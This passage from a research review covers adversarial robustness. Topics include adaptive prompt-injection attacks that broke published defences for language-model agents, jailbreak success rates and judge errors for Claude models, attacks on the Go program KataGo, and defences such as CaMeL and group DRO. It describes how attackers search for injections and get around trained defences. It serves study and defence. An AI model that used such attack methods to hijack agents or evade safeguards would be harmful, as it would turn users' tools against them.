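For images, the evidence is good. Athalye and colleagues broke many other defences but could not break the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained in this way. For language models, the conclusion is partly an extrapolation. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both train on simple injections written beforehand, and circuit breakers don't search for jailbreaks at all, so their failure is what we would expect if the claim is true. Data Sentinel's developers used a minimax objective to make its detecting model sensitive to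 adaptive injections, but it failed too, so even this kind of training doesn't guarantee protection against a new attacker. The 12 defences did not include R2D2 or MixAT, which optimise jailbreaks in the loop, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those would have done better.

Other results are mixed. MixAT became much weaker when its developers generated all the attacks in advance, but activation consistency training used only fixed prompts and still withstood a trained attacker on three of five models. That attacker differed from the one Nasr and colleagues built, and it might have succeeded with more resources. Optimising attacks during training currently seems the safer choice for language models, but there is too little evidence to call it a requirement.

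### An attacker with no budget limit

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They don't count a defence as secure if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of chips, since many attackers could afford that.

An ASR of 96% under this assumption means that a determined searcher can find a working attack in nearly every case. It doesn't mean that 96% of injected emails will work. Most senders of malicious email won't run a search, and one who does may lack the feedback that the search attack received, which was the agent's outputs and, for filters, the filter's confidence score. Someone writing to a stranger's email agent would normally see neither, although they could test attacks on their own copy if the model or product is public.

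The number of queries is more informative about practical risk. When the search succeeded against the ordinary Llama model, it needed a median of 14 queries to find its first working injection. Against Meta-SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, it needed 37. That is about 2.6 times as many, but still very few.

PIGuard slowed the search more. When it protected GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 49% of cases, with a median of 82 queries. But the agent completed only 53.61% of ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 72.16% without it. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers, as part of a larger defence.

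### What repetition does to a low success rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

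Someone who can make 100 independent attempts will probably get through a defence with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%, even though that rate looks excellent.

Ruling out such a rate takes a large test. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts could still have an almost two in three chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 1%, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

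Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the risk lower or higher. If 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed request doesn't help. But an attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed. The search attack learned this way and reached a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 5% for static attacks.

In one competition scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, compared with 0.4% when MELON defended it. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.4% success rate would have an 86.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries. But Nasr and colleagues warn that many submissions came from beginners or from people sending the same text repeatedly, so the average is a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed. In several scenarios, the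 share of successful submissions was higher with a defence than without one.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If the attacker sends 10,000 users an injection that works on 1% of email agents, it will hijack 100 agents on average, and no user will see more than one suspicious message.

### When the judge is wrong

An ASR is only as accurate as the judge that counts the successes. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a small preprint, compared seven open models on 250 prompts each. One judge was a program that looked for a list of refusal phrases and counted most responses without one as successful attacks. The other was a language model that read the content. For two generations of Llama, they gave the following ASRs:

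| Judge | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| Language model | 17.2% | 18.4% |

The newer model was far less safe by the first judge's scores. Much of the gap arose because the program recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not those with curly ones. It counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1's refusals as successful attacks, and these errors alone account for almost 20 percentage points.

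The second judge isn't necessarily right either. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated it against people's judgements, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge also counts responses that are only partly harmful. Across all seven models, the attack success rate was 29.1% with those responses and 2.6% without them.

One way to validate a judge is to compare its ASR with the ASR based on human annotations. Xu and colleagues measure the difference between the two, but mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose people mark 20 of 100 responses as harmful and the judge also marks 20, but only ten are the same. The two ASRs are equal, although the judge is wrong about 20 responses. Xu and colleagues therefore also use Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on individual responses beyond what chance would produce. In this example it is 0.375,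 where 1 is perfect agreement.

An automated attacker makes these errors worse because it searches for whatever raises its score. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to exploit models' tendency to echo repeated text. This earned a high score but was not evidence about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Even the programs that grade AgentDojo tasks made mistakes during the competition, and human judges had to settle appeals.

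Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys, 20 of which assessed attacks only by attack success rate.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. The main comparison used TAP, an adaptive attack, and PAP, a persuasion attack that rewords each request only once. A response counted as harmful only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, agreed.

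| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that received any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among answered attempts, TAP | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR among answered attempts, PAP | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest ASR. A developer replacing Fable 5 with its successor could not have assumed the new version was at least as robust. The ASR did not rise for every type of request, though. Under TAP, it fell from 10.17% to 5.49% for requests that endanger children.

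Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from returning an empty response to almost half of the attempts. When it answered, TAP succeeded nearly as often as against Opus 4.8. An empty response still stops the attacker, but it may also stop legitimate users. The study used only harmful requests, so it can't show how much usefulness Fable 5 lost in exchange for its lower ASR. Under PAP, the large differences remain when only answered attempts are counted.

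Franco also tested the two older models with six fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encoding it. These succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, with about 47,000 attempts on each model. A test with only these fixed attacks would have made both models look almost immune.

The ranking depends on the judges, which differed widely in strictness. One confirmed 20.0% of the responses it saw, and another confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate however many judges had to agree. But if one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 would be the least robust model instead of Fable 5.1. People read only small samples of the responses.

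The ASRs are probably also lower than a determined attacker could achieve. The five judges saw only responses that an earlier automated check had flagged, so any harmful response the check missed counted as a failed attack. TAP had at most three rounds of revision, none of the attacks was designed for these models' defences, and no human attackers took part. However, Franco tested the models without the additional filters and monitoring that a finished product might have, which may have made the ASRs higher than they would be for such a product.

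The most serious limitation is in the comparison between the two Fable models. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer language model to write the jailbreaks. He argues that the newer attacker doesn't explain the higher attack success rate, because a stronger attacker would have raised it for both kinds of attack and the increase was concentrated in PAP. But PAP depends on a single well-written message, so a model that writes more persuasively could have produced much of that increase. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle whether it did, but Franco has not yet done so.

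## Why trained robustness fails against new kinds of attack

Adaptive attackers broke 12 published defences, including models trained to resist injections, but that result doesn't show why the training failed. The training may have left out whole types of attack, or resistance to one type may interfere with resistance to another. The attacker may also have an advantage from moving last, or the defender may have used too little computation. These explanations call for different remedies, so it matters how much of the failure each one accounts for.

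### Types of attack missing from the training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained 48 image classifiers on 100 classes from ImageNet. They then tested models trained on the usual small pixel changes against six other attacks. One changes a few pixels a lot, one warps the picture, and one alters its compressed JPEG form. The others add fog, snow or patterned noise, which the attacker adjusts to do the most damage.

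A score of 100 means that a model does as well against an attack as the best models trained on that attack, not that it is 100% accurate. The table's first column gives the largest change to a pixel value allowed in training, out of 255.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score against small pixel changes | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
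| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on small pixel changes helped against the other attacks, tripling the average score at a limit of 4. But raising the limit from 4 to 16 made the model more robust to the attack it trained on and less robust to the others. A developer who tested only with small pixel changes would have chosen 16 and missed the drop in robustness to the other attacks.

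Adding another attack to the training didn't solve the problem. Training on changes with a limited ℓ2 norm instead gave a best average score of 50.7, and training on both kinds of change took twice the computation but raised this only to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of the training pictures and uses no attacks, raised the average score of one ordinary network from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training gives a larger gain, but it does reduce that accuracy.

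### Types of attack that conflict

A model may also be unable to resist two types of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for the toy dataset that Tsipras and colleagues had used to argue that robustness reduces accuracy. In the earlier example, the strong feature matches the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and the faint features average 0.03 in the positive class and −0.03 in the negative.

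Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by 0.06, and an ℓ1 attacker can make changes that add up to 2. The ℓ∞ attacker reverses the faint features of an input from the positive class, and the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input from the negative class. Both inputs now have a strong feature that is +1 with 90% probability and faint features that average −0.03. They have the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier that does better on one must do worse on the other. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, can't fall below 50%, the rate it would get by guessing.

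The conflict is much milder on real pictures. A CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ∞ changes kept 71.0% accuracy under them, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes for each picture. Training on whichever change did more damage raised the 16.4% to 61.1%. Without the conflict, the best possible result would have been 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on ℓ1 changes alone. The conflict lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, far less than leaving ℓ1 changes out of the training did.

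One possible response is to train on every known type of attack, but the computation required grows in proportion to the number of types. This training can also fail in new ways. On MNIST, networks trained on three types learned to mask their gradients, and their accuracy fell to about 50% under attacks that don't use gradients.

Attackers can also combine types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on small pixel changes and on small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. On MNIST, allowing combinations reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Training on each type separately may therefore not cover their combinations.

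### A superhuman Go program that amateurs can outplay

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead through possible moves. With 4,096 visits per move, the measure of how much it searches, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

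In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program could only make legal moves. During training, it could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attack used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

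Repeating the training against the repaired program exposed a worse weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits.

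The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a particular weakness. People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then beat a highly ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version. The retrained attacker used a slightly different form of the same attack and won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

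### Three defences for Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on cyclic positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer.

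New attackers beat all three defences. The last column gives the attacker's training computation, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the defended program's training computation.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
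| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. As with the failures on ImageNet, the training hadn't covered this type of attack.

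The cyclic attacks need a different explanation, because KataGo had trained on cyclic positions. After each of the nine rounds, it could beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time with moderate search. The next attacker usually succeeded by changing the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring can be captured.

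Tseng and colleagues used the transformer to test one possible reason for this. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks like KataGo's might misjudge large groups of stones because they build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The transformer had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games. The attacker's computation looks high in the table because the transformer had much less training than KataGo, and most of the attacker's computation had gone into the original attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

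The nine rounds did provide some protection. The separate attacker won 81% of games when the hardened program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. However, the training also made the program weaker overall. When both used 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of games to the version of KataGo it had started from.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easy to achieve there. The attacker has a limited set of legal moves, winning is exactly defined, and the defended program plays far better than any human. A program can also play robustly without playing worse. The researchers knew which attack to stop, and people can explain the defence to a beginner. An email agent has none of these advantages, so the same kind of training is unlikely to work better for it.

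The analogy has limits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and language models don't learn mainly by self-play. The attackers could practise on an exact copy of their opponent, which outsiders often can't do with a commercial agent. However, the original attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without any practice against it.

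### How costs grow with the size of the model

If failures come from too little training, larger models and more computation might fix them. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models performed simple classification tasks, such as detecting spam, and the attacks included GCG.

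Making a model larger did not reliably protect it. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but used more computation, because each example took more to process.

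To compare attack and defence, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to reach an attack success rate of 2% after a given amount of adversarial training. Over the range they studied, the relationship is roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

where each C is an amount of computation. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. When both sides double their computation, the attacker therefore gains. This was true at every model size they tested.

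However, the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large adversarially trained model could take more computation than defending it. The largest models in the study are small by current standards, so researchers could test this prediction on newer ones. The comparison also leaves out that the defender trains a model once, while an attacker who uses GCG on one prompt at a time has to repeat the computation for every attack. That helps the defender unless the attacker finds one suffix that works on many prompts.

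### Giving the model more time to reason

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer and did no adversarial training for the tasks.

In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, where the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page containing planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning lowered the attacks' success rate, often to near zero. The method is attractive because more reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training often reduces it.

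More reasoning was a less reliable defence when the policy was unclear. Attackers who wanted harmful information could often word a request so that answering it didn't clearly violate the policy, and extra reasoning didn't stop them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more accurately with more time but still needs someone to settle what an ambiguous law means.

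Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found similar benefits from longer reasoning in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could access it, longer reasoning consistently reduced the models' robustness. One plausible reason is that a longer chain of reasoning gives harmful content more places to appear, even when the final answer is safe.

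*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, so adversarial training should make each additional step of reasoning more useful. The two defences may therefore work best together. But the model most needs help against attacks that are unlike anything in training, and if the proposal is right, reasoning will be least effective against them.

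The Go results are similar. More search almost eliminated the separate attacker's wins against the nine-round defence. It helped much less against the original cyclic attack, which still won 72% of games when KataGo used more than 2,000 times as much search. At that setting, a single move would take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

### Patching holes and raising the attacker's cost

Zaremba and colleagues describe the safety training of language models as a game of "whack-a-mole". Developers train on the attacks they know, and attackers find others. A safety policy can help decide whether a given prompt is an attack, but it doesn't give developers an efficient way to find all the prompts they should train on.

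The compute needed to attack KataGo, a Go program, supports this pessimistic view. Wang and colleagues needed 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 chip) to update the cyclic attack after KataGo's first round of adversarial training. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for more than twice as long. Tseng and colleagues needed only about 290 more GPU-days to update that attacker again, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 47% the year before. Another update, against the December 2023 version, took about 1,100 GPU-days, so the compute needed varies widely. But there is no sign that it rose as KataGo's training continued, probably because each new attacker could start from the last.

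An attack also becomes much easier to carry out once somebody has found it. The Go expert needed only game records to learn the attack. If an attacker spends $10,000 finding an injection that works on 100,000 email agents, the search costs ten cents per victim.

There is still a strong case for making attacks harder, because real attackers have limited time and money, and many will give up or choose an easier target. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computation against the adversarially trained KataGo than against the original. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the separate attacker stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Defenders can also respond to known attacks with relatively little computation. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.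 Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers can find varied attacks using less computation.

Both views fit the evidence. The value of patching depends on how quickly the defender learns of a new attack. A company that detects an injection on its first day and updates the agent within a week may prevent most of the harm. Patching is much less useful if the attack leaves no trace, or if a single success is disastrous.

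### Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

A different response is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended this in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* contrasts injected prompts with an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a website field, such as a search box, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately from the commands, so the database never treats the input as a command.

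A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. StruQ marks the boundary between them, but how reliably the model follows it depends on its training. Ordinary software around the model can still enforce firm limits.

The NCSC compares an agent compromised by prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its special permissions. According to The Record, the NCSC regards prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove and that organisations must manage through careful design and operation, which may mean using language models for fewer things.

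For an email agent, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | What a hijacked agent could still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| It can read and draft emails but not send them | Give a false summary or write a misleading draft | Automatic replies |
| It needs approval before each email | Send anything a hurried user approves | Time, and tasks that run unattended |
| It can write only to existing contacts | Send a resignation letter to the chief executive | Replies to new people |
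| It chooses its actions before reading any email | Carry out those actions with false details | Tasks in which an email determines what to do next |

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, builds on the last of these limits. It uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other extracts details from the untrusted data but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a security rule.

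Suppose the user asks such an agent to pay a bill. The program reads the bill, extracts the amount and the payee, and makes one payment. An injected instruction to empty the account can't add a second payment, however persuasive it is, because the model that reads it can't make payments. The attacker can still put a false account number on the bill, so the software also needs a rule about which accounts the agent may pay without asking. The protection covers new wordings because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it does depend on good rules and on software that enforces them correctly.

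An agent is less useful if it has to choose its actions in advance. It can't go through an inbox and do whatever the messages require, because it doesn't know what they require until it has read them. For such requests, users have to approve the agent's actions one at a time or rely on its training to resist the attack. The Record mentions another proposed safeguard that its author acknowledged would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

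## Robustness to manipulation and robustness to distribution shift

A model's inputs can differ from its training data even without an attacker. A classifier trained on daytime photographs may have to classify images taken at night, and an email agent may be deployed at a company whose staff write differently. Researchers call any such difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift. Some shifts introduce entirely new kinds of object. Others keep the objects but change the background or style, for instance from photographs to sketches. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) concentrates on this second kind.

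An attack is also a distribution shift, since the altered inputs differ from the training data. But an attacker chooses the change after seeing the model, or at least its outputs, and searches for inputs on which the model fails. A natural shift such as fog affects easy and hard pictures alike, so it is less targeted at the model's weaknesses. However, it can change the input far more than a typical threat model allows.

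Training against the worst case need not protect against natural shifts outside the uncertainty set, because the worst case is only the worst within that set. Suppose a classifier has a proof that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value alters its answer on a given picture. Camera noise that moves each value by at most three levels is inside the set, so the proof covers it. Halving the picture's contrast around mid-grey moves a pixel from a brightness of 200 to 164, a change of 36 levels. The proof no longer applies, though the classifier may still get the picture right.

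Many natural shifts introduce new pictures rather than altering existing ones. A photograph of a ship from an unfamiliar angle, for example, isn't a slightly changed version of anything in the training data. Other shifts may simply make some kinds of picture more common. The objective used by Mądry and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the attacker can alter each picture but can't change how often each kind appears.

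### Taking the worst case over distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the whole data distribution vary. The trainer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions the model might meet and minimises the average loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

One choice for 𝒬 is every distribution close to the training distribution. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average penalty for turning one distribution into the other by moving inputs. The penalty for moving an input is often the square of the distance it moves. If the average squared distance can be at most 1, an attacker could move every picture by a distance of 1, or move 1% of the pictures by a distance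 of 10 and leave the rest alone. The attacker can therefore make larger changes to the pictures where they do most harm, whereas the usual pixel limit is the same for every picture.

The Wasserstein distance also allows inputs that never appeared in training. Some other measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, work well only when the possible inputs stay the same and their frequencies change.

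Solving this problem for a fixed budget is impractical with deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues instead charged the attacker a price γ for each unit of cost. For a training example z₀, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_{z}\big\{L(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

where c is the cost of moving z₀ to z. The trainer finds the best z by gradient ascent and takes a training step on it, as in ordinary adversarial training.

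The attacker's problem is easy to solve if the penalty for changing the input has a large enough weight. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, the loss at z is 1 + 2z + 3z², and the penalty is z² multiplied by the weight. With a weight of 5, the attacker maximises 1 + 2z − 2z², which has a single peak at z = 0.5, so gradient ascent will find it. With a weight of 2, the attacker maximises 1 + 2z + z², which grows without limit. A single peak also rules out ties between worst inputs, which can send ordinary adversarial training in the wrong direction.

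The penalty γ also gives a certificate that, for any budget ρ, the worst average loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ. In the example, φ is 1.5 when γ is 5, so with a budget of 0.25 the loss can't exceed 5 × 0.25 + 1.5 = 2.75. The loss equals 2.75 at z = 0.5, the furthest point this budget allows, so the bound can't be improved here.

Sinha and colleagues claim these guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. More robustness requires a smaller penalty for changing the input, and when the penalty is too small, the search for the worst-case input no longer has a single peak. The loss also has to change smoothly with the input, which excludes ReLU units, though smooth alternatives exist. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. A set defined by distance between pixels consists mainly of pictures close to the originals, and a foggy street is far from the same street in sunshine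 by that measure. The method therefore protects against a narrower range of shifts than its name suggests.

### Protecting known groups

The trainer could make 𝒬 large enough to include foggy streets, but it would then include many implausible distributions as well, and the model would become overcautious. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used what people already know about likely failures. Their method, group DRO, divides the training data into groups and lets 𝒬 contain every possible mixture of them. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes

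$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

where P<sub>g</sub> is the distribution of group g. For example, suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and a developer has to choose between two models:

| Model | Error, common group | Error, rare group | Average error | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
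| Second | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

Ordinary training selects the first model and group DRO selects the second. If the groups' proportions stay the same in use, the second model makes more mistakes overall, but it makes fewer once the rare group's share exceeds about 12%. A developer might still choose it at 5% if the first model's 40% error rate for some users is unacceptable.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a spurious (irrelevant) feature usually goes along with the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, a language model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can learn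 to treat them as a sign of contradiction.

The table shows accuracy on whichever group each model handled worst:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, group DRO helped on only one dataset. Large networks can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so the loss on the worst group falls almost to zero, leaving group DRO almost nothing to improve. The networks memorise the rare examples without learning to handle new ones. Stopping early prevents this but leaves some training errors. Ordinary training concentrates these errors in the rare group, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Group DRO with early stopping reduced average accuracy by one to four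 percentage points compared with ordinary training without early stopping.

Sagawa and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the group of every training example, and their method protects only against new mixtures of those groups. A model trained this way should cope if waterbirds on land become common, but a waterbird in a car park belongs to none of the groups. The objective also does not include small malicious changes to pixels.

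### Where resisting attacks also helps with noise

The two kinds of robustness have different uncertainty sets, but training for one could still improve the other. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the best theoretical reason to expect this.

Suppose a linear classifier labels a picture correctly but mislabels 1% of the copies made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each pixel value. The distance from the picture to the nearest error is then 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 0.23. The same formula gives the certified radius in randomised smoothing. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. An attacker can cause an error with a much smaller change because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary between the labels, whereas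 the attacker can move the picture directly towards it.

Neural networks aren't linear, but the distances that Ford and colleagues measured for several of them were close to this prediction. They therefore argue that adversarial examples are unsurprising, given how often these networks fail on noisy pictures. A related theorem shows that if any classifier misclassifies more than a small share of noisy pictures, most noisy pictures must be close to one that it misclassifies. So a classifier can be very robust around noisy pictures only if it rarely misclassifies them.

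In experiments, robustness to attacks and robustness to noise mostly go together. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network handled noise and blur better than an ordinary one, and training on random noise gave some protection against attacks. Several earlier defences that had only masked their gradients did not improve accuracy in noise. Testing a defence in noise is therefore an easy check, since it needs no search for attacks. It isn't conclusive, because an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks without doing better in noise.

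Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a clearer separation between ordinary and adversarial errors, using an artificial visual task with almost unlimited training data. Ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, on pictures that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Limiting the attacker to the kind of pictures the task produces removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Most attacks in this experiment therefore relied on pictures that would never occur naturally, and a defence against those wouldn't necessarily improve performance on natural ones.

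Adversarial training can also produce a better starting point for learning new tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks after further training on 12 other classification tasks, and on finding and outlining objects. The robust networks did as well or better, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. This benefit differs from robustness to an unexpected shift, because the networks were trained on examples from each new task.

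### Where it makes natural shifts harder

The same CIFAR-10 network that improved on noisy pictures became much worse on foggy and low-contrast ones. At the most severe loss of contrast, it was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by separating pictures into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are differences between neighbouring pixels, such as fine texture.

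Ordinary networks use both low-frequency and high-frequency information in images. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures with so much low-frequency information removed that people could hardly see what was left, and the network was still right more than half the time. Small attacks and random noise disturb the high frequencies relatively strongly, so training on them teaches a network to rely on the low ones. Fog and reduced contrast mainly disturb the low frequencies, which leaves such a network with less information it can use.

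To test the explanation, the researchers added noise restricted to particular frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise was in only the lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained network did far better with high-frequency noise.

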